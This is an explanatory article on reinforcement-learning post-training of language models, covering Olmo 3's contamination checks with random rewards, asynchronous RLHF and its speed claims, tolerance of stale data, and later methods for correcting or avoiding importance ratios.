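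Ai2's model card, *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, gives a data cutoff of December 2023. The main test sets are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and both came after that date. The cutoff does not rule out contamination, however, because the midtraining data includes solutions written by later models.

### Benchmark results

On AIME, the RL-Zero mathematics model improved sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts also rose, which suggests training did more than make the model repeat solutions it already found easily. In the mixed run, performance improved in every domain, but less than when the team trained on that domain alone.

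The team soon revised its baseline. Version 3.1 raised the answer limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and stopped ignoring answers that hit it. Ignoring them had seemed to speed up training, but the policy got no penalty for running over, and its answers grew longer. Version 3.1 learned more slowly at first, then overtook version 3.0 and levelled off at around 50 percent on AIME. A new method that beat version 3.0 might therefore owe its advantage to the older settings.

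Ettinger and colleagues also compared RL-Zero with DAPO, a widely used RLVR recipe, applied to Qwen 2.5 32B. Olmo reached similar scores with less than a quarter of the parameters and about a tenth of the training steps. It therefore needs less compute as a test bed, but the comparison does not show that its training recipe is better, because the two base models differ. Despite its name, RL-Zero starts from a base model that has already seen examples of reasoning, since Olmo 3's midtraining data includes many worked solutions from reasoning models. An early base model with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer solutions during reinforcement learning.

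### The random-reward test

To check for remaining leaks, the team trained Olmo 3 with random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which Ettinger and colleagues took as evidence that the cleaning had worked. This assumes that random rewards would have raised the scores if the model had memorized the tests.

Researchers disagree about what such gains mean. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes them to the model's existing accuracy, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce by chance. The paper argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, since its datasets are not on Qwen's published list of sources, but that list cannot rule out copies in a large web crawl.

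Mao, Yu and colleagues posed a more direct challenge in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), using public checkpoints of OLMo 2, the previous generation. Random rewards still produced large gains on newly generated problems once midtraining had begun. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5 to 68.5 percent accuracy. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. They argue that random rewards can bring out skills a model already has but does not use reliably.

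This mainly undermines the claim that a gain from random rewards implies a leak. Olmo 3 showed no gain, so its result could still stand, but the new experiments also make a null result harder to interpret. The effect depends on the checkpoint and varies greatly between runs. In one set of 16 runs, the best run rose from 13.5 to 57 percent while the average gain was only 13.7 points, so a few runs could easily miss the effect. AIME is also much harder than the problems Mao and colleagues used. A better check would apply random rewards to the model that the Olmo team trained on uncleaned data. If its scores rose on the leaked benchmarks while the clean model's stayed flat, that would show the test can detect a leak in Olmo 3.

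## Asynchronous RLHF: generating and training at the same time

The policy has to generate answers before it can learn from them, whether the reward comes from a learned model or a fixed rule. The fastest software for generating text is separate from the software for training, and a large model rarely leaves enough memory to run both on one processor. Developers can run them on separate groups of processors, but in on-policy training one group then sits idle while the other works. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed running both groups at once, so that the policy learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself.

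### One training cycle

Suppose training has reached step 5. One processor uses the current weights, θ₅, to write answers to the fifth batch of prompts, while the other processors score the answers that the policy wrote to the fourth batch with weights θ₄ and use them to update θ₅ to θ₆. When both groups have finished, they exchange the new answers and weights and begin the next step, so the training data are always one step old.

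The team timed this on GSM8K with one processor for generation and three for training. In a synchronous step, generation took 12.2 seconds, checking the answers 0.1 and training 12.8, for a total of 25.5 seconds with a little overhead. Perfect overlap would have cut this to 12.9 seconds, the time for checking and training alone. The asynchronous step took 15.1 seconds. The researchers attribute the extra 2.2 seconds to copying weights between processors and to Python, which runs only one thread at a time.

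Overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed, and only if the two take equally long, as they almost do in these timings. If generation took 2 seconds and training 23, overlap could save at most 2 of the 25 seconds.

### How much staleness RLHF tolerates

Before building the asynchronous system, the team measured how much training on stale data hurts performance. They used the TL;DR task with Pythia models and a gold reward model from the N+ study. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches of 512 summaries and then trained on them in sequence. The first update was on-policy, and the last used data that were N − 1 updates old. Every run had 256 updates, so there were 256 rounds of generation with N = 1 but only four with N = 64. The team used the gold reward model to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones. To track drift, they measured the SFT model's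 perplexity on the policy's summaries, which rises as the policy moves away from the SFT model.

PPO's win rate fell as N rose, though N = 1 and N = 2 were nearly the same. On a Pareto frontier graph, all the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve, but runs with staler data didn't get as far along it. Staleness therefore slowed PPO without worsening its trade-off between reward and drift. A longer run might catch up, but the extra steps would use up some of the time that asynchrony saves.

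PPO was the best method on fresh data, but Online DPO was the most robust to stale data and the only one to learn reasonably well at N = 64. To check whether Online DPO benefits just from seeing two answers per prompt, the team also fine-tuned a model on the better of two answers. That method lost performance with stale data, so the researchers suspect that Online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a better answer with a worse one. RLOO's decline supports this explanation because the paper's settings also give RLOO two answers per prompt, although the main text counts only one.

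Larger policies tolerated stale data better. With Online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy ended far from its best result at N = 16 and N = 32, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at N = 64. Policies trained with larger reward models reached the same win rate with less drift but were no more tolerant of stale data.

The tests only roughly imitate asynchronous training, which has a constant lag of one step, because their staleness grows from zero to N − 1 within each round. Their average staleness equals one step between N = 2 and N = 4, where Online DPO still performed close to its best. On TL;DR, the real asynchronous system matched synchronous training in both win rate and drift at all three model sizes.

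### The dispute over importance ratios

The RLOO in these tests was the team's own variant, Proximal RLOO. Ordinary RLOO assumes that the current policy wrote the answers. In a stale batch, some answers turn up more often than the current policy would write them, and others less often. Proximal RLOO corrects for this by multiplying the gradient of each answer by an importance ratio:

[π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] · A · ∇ log π(y|x)

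π_old is the policy that generated the answer, and A is the answer's reward minus the baseline. If an answer has a probability of 0.02 under the old policy and 0.01 under the current one, it appears twice as often as it would under the current policy, so the ratio halves its weight. Proximal RLOO also clips the ratio, as PPO does.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Strub, a co-author of Elastic Reset, had argued earlier in 2024 that RLOO needs no such correction. Their method, Contrastive Policy Gradient, puts the ratio inside a logarithm and maximizes A · log [π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]. This equals A · [log π(y|x) − log π_old(y|x)], and since π_old does not depend on the weights being trained, its term drops out of the gradient, leaving the gradient of ordinary RLOO. Flet-Berliac's team took this as a sign that RLOO already suits off-policy data. Noukhovitch's team replied that a gradient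 without π_old cannot account for which policy generated the answers.

In their test, Contrastive Policy Gradient's performance dropped to zero at N = 16, while Proximal RLOO kept working. The result favors Proximal RLOO as a method, but it doesn't show that the ratio was responsible, because the clipping could also have caused the difference.

### Putting idle processors to work

If generation is slower than training, the training processors can use their otherwise idle time to make several updates on each batch. With two or three updates per batch, the two smaller policies reached a higher win rate from the same number of summaries, but they drifted more for the same win rate.

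If training is slower than generation, the generating processor has time to produce more answers. At 2.8 billion parameters, it was idle half the time. The team used it to generate four summaries per prompt instead of two, and trained only on the best and worst. The gap in reward within each pair roughly doubled, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps, even with half the learning rate. But the policy again drifted further, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

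### Results on larger models

To train a general chatbot, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations and then applied Online DPO. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to human-written ones 31.8 percent of the time. Online DPO raised this to 57.2 percent in both the synchronous and asynchronous runs. PPO reached 53.0 percent in the synchronous run and 52.6 percent in the asynchronous one. PPO's answers were about a fifth shorter, so Online DPO's higher scores may partly reflect GPT-4o favoring longer answers.

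On GSM8K, the team trained Rho 1B, a small model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 40.3 percent to 52.2 percent with synchronous Online DPO and to 52.6 percent with asynchronous Online DPO. The difference between the two methods is about five of the 1,319 test problems.

### Checking the speed claims

"Faster" can mean that a run takes less time or that it does more work per minute, and the two percentages differ. A run that takes half as long saves 50 percent of the time but does 100 percent more work per minute. The table gives both percentages, calculated from the paper's running times.

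| Run | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Added speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Online DPO | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 69% |
| Chatbot, Online DPO (main text) | 230 min | 142 min | 38% | 62% |
| Chatbot, Online DPO (appendix) | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 38% |
| Chatbot, PPO (appendix) | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 14% |

The paper's claimed 68 percent gain for GSM8K is an increase in speed. For the chatbot, the paper gives two different pairs of run times and calls the asynchronous run 38 percent faster in both places. That figure is the reduction in time for the first pair and the increase in speed for the second. The appendix lists step times of 54 seconds for synchronous training and 39 for asynchronous, or 210 and 151 minutes over 233 steps, which supports the second pair. The chatbot gain, measured the same way as the GSM8K result, is therefore about 38 percent.

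The caption for PPO also gives 38 percent, but the times show a gain of only 14 percent. A small gain is expected because overlap hides generation time, while PPO's extra value function adds only to training time. PPO and Online DPO both saved about an hour, but the PPO run was more than twice as long.

The 25 percent gain on TL;DR mixes the benefit of overlap with that of faster software. The synchronous run generated summaries with Hugging Face's training library, while the asynchronous run used vLLM, a library built for fast generation. In the team's test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was twelve times as fast. The GSM8K and chatbot comparisons used vLLM for both runs, so they are better evidence for asynchrony itself. The paper's introduction also says that writing four summaries per prompt makes training about 250 percent faster, but a later section gives the gain as 2.5 times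 the synchronous speed, which is 150 percent faster.

Noukhovitch and colleagues concede that well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform their setup, but argue that such libraries are hard to keep up to date. Each has to convert the model back and forth between training and generation software that keeps changing. For example, NVIDIA's developers needed six weeks to fit a new version of their own generation library into their RLHF software, and the next version came out the same week.

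### Adoption

Asynchronous training was soon used to train released models. Noukhovitch's team added the one-step method to open-instruct, the training library of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Tulu 3* (2024) describes PPO training that always uses the second-latest batch of answers, which keeps the lag fixed and makes runs easier to reproduce. Ai2 then trained *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) with the updated Tulu 3.1 recipe. Its published training command calls an open-instruct script with "vllm_thread" in the name. The name is consistent with generation running alongside training, but it does not establish how old the data were.

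In the blog post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, Lambert calls active sampling a major advantage of asynchronous training, because generation does not have to stop while a batch fills up. Noukhovitch lists both techniques among the open-instruct features he has worked on.

Other developers have adopted asynchronous training. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares sixteen open-source libraries designed around it, in preparation for adding an asynchronous trainer to TRL. Documented settings often keep the lag short. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* limits the lag to one step in its example and describes an importance-sampling correction as required for convergence. Prime Intellect's *Async* gives a default of two steps, which leaves time to send new weights over the internet to processors elsewhere.

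### Updating the weights in mid-answer

Reasoning models made idle time a bigger problem, since one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO adds to the delay because it cannot compute a baseline until every answer to a prompt is complete. The finished answers grow staler in the meantime.

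*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with in-flight weight updates. After each training step, the processors generating answers pause briefly, load the new weights and continue their unfinished answers. The start of a long answer may come from a much older policy than its end, but no processor has to wait for the longest answer.

The PipelineRL team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics with 128 processors. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional setup that made 32 updates per round of generation. With 64 updates per round, conventional training diverged. The factor of two is partly an estimate, because the team measured the conventional setup on fewer processors and calculated how fast it would run on 128.

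### Why training collapses

Stale data can do worse than slow training down. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, varying the learning rate and the number of updates, S, between refreshes of the generating model's weights. Both models gave the same pattern:

| Learning rate | Stable | Collapsed | Updates before collapse |
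|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none | S = 8, 16, 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | none | S = 8, 16, 32 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | S = 8 | S = 16, 32 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | S = 8, 16 | S = 32 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate, which tracks how far the policy can move before the generating model's weights are refreshed. Among unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. A run can therefore improve for hundreds of updates and still be unstable. The collapse times are approximate because most settings had only one random seed and the researchers recorded collapse only when the weights were refreshed.

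The thresholds do not carry over to other setups. The 2024 TL;DR experiments used an initial learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so even N = 2 gives a product of 6 × 10⁻⁶, above the level at which the Llama models collapsed. Yet PPO with N = 2 did almost as well as on-policy training. Song and colleagues therefore advise developers to find the limit for each model with a few trial runs.

### Corrections for stale data

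Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace collapse to the importance ratios. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply and a few answers can end up dominating the update. They measure this with the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + w_B)² / (w₁² + … + w_B²)

Here w₁ to w_B are the ratios of the B answers in a batch. Four answers with equal ratios count as four. If one ratio is 9 and the other three are 1, they count as only 1.7. In their experiments, this number fell before training collapsed.

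Their method, VCPO, scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, so the learning rate halves when the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its on-policy value. It also adjusts the baseline to reduce noise. On a task that combined mathematics with tool use, VCPO with a two-step lag matched the best synchronous accuracy in 42 hours instead of 105. In other tests it stayed stable with data up to 128 steps old.

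Clipping large ratios also limits the influence of single answers, but it biases the update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bias by capping the average ratio of all the answers to a prompt. Suppose the cap is 1.2 and four answers have ratios of 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A rule that discards every answer above the cap would lose the first one, but this method keeps all four because their average is only 1. If the average were 2.4, the method would halve the weight of every answer, which preserves the direction of the update. The paper proves that the bias from this rescaling disappears as the group grows, whereas the bias from clipping each answer can remain. In experiments with Qwen3 models, the method performed best among the stable methods when delays were long.

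### "Align and Filter"

Noukhovitch later co-authored *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer et al., 2026), which separates two kinds of lag. Backward lag exists before training on a batch begins, because an older policy generated the data. Forward lag builds up as repeated updates on that batch change the policy.

Their method, VACO, handles backward lag by re-estimating once per batch how much better or worse each action was than the current policy's average. For forward lag, it measures the average gap between the old and new policies' probabilities. If the gap exceeds a threshold, VACO drops the examples whose updates would widen it. PPO's clipping instead applies to each example separately, even when the policy as a whole has barely changed.

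In simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds, VACO performed better under backward lag than PPO and other standard methods. The team then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K, with N from 1 to 32 and three seeds per setting. As N rose, accuracy fell with ordinary clipping, in line with the 2024 results, but it fell much less with VACO. At N = 4 and N = 8, VACO dropped no data, although PPO's rule clipped throughout. This suggests that ordinary clipping discards useful data.

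The GSM8K test involves only forward lag, because each round starts with answers from the current policy. The one-step delay in Asynchronous RLHF is backward lag, which Honari and colleagues tested only on robots. It is therefore still unknown how well VACO works when a language model is trained asynchronously.

### Leaving out the ratio

In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) avoid importance ratios. They start from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the generating model as the reference. The formula determines how much more or less probable each answer should become, and their method, OAPL, trains the policy towards those targets by least squares. For example, with β = 1 and two correct answers out of four, the correct ones should become 1.46 times as probable and the wrong ones 0.54 times.

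Because the targets are the same whichever policy generated the answers, OAPL can train on much older data. On coding tasks, it learned from data up to 400 updates old and matched DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with GRPO, using about a third as many generated answers. It also beat a version of GRPO that uses importance sampling on three mathematics competitions.

The result weakens one side of the argument about Contrastive Policy Gradient, since a loss can evidently work well with stale data without an importance ratio. It may also help explain why Online DPO did so well in 2024, since DPO comes from the same formula for the optimal policy and also has no importance ratio.

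### Overlap without stale data

Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, criticize Asynchronous RLHF for giving up on-policy training when much of the speed is possible with it. Their system starts training as soon as the first answer in a batch is ready, while other processors are still generating the rest. It adds up the gradients but changes the weights only after processing the whole batch. Every answer therefore comes from the current policy, and the update is mathematically the same as in synchronous training.

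Lu and Luo report roughly double the throughput from overlap alone. Based on the 2024 GSM8K timings, their approach could in principle save nearly as much time as the one-step method, with no staleness to correct. It is less efficient when answer lengths vary, because the weights cannot change until the longest answer is finished, and the training processors may run out of work near the end of each batch. PipelineRL keeps them busy by allowing some stale tokens.
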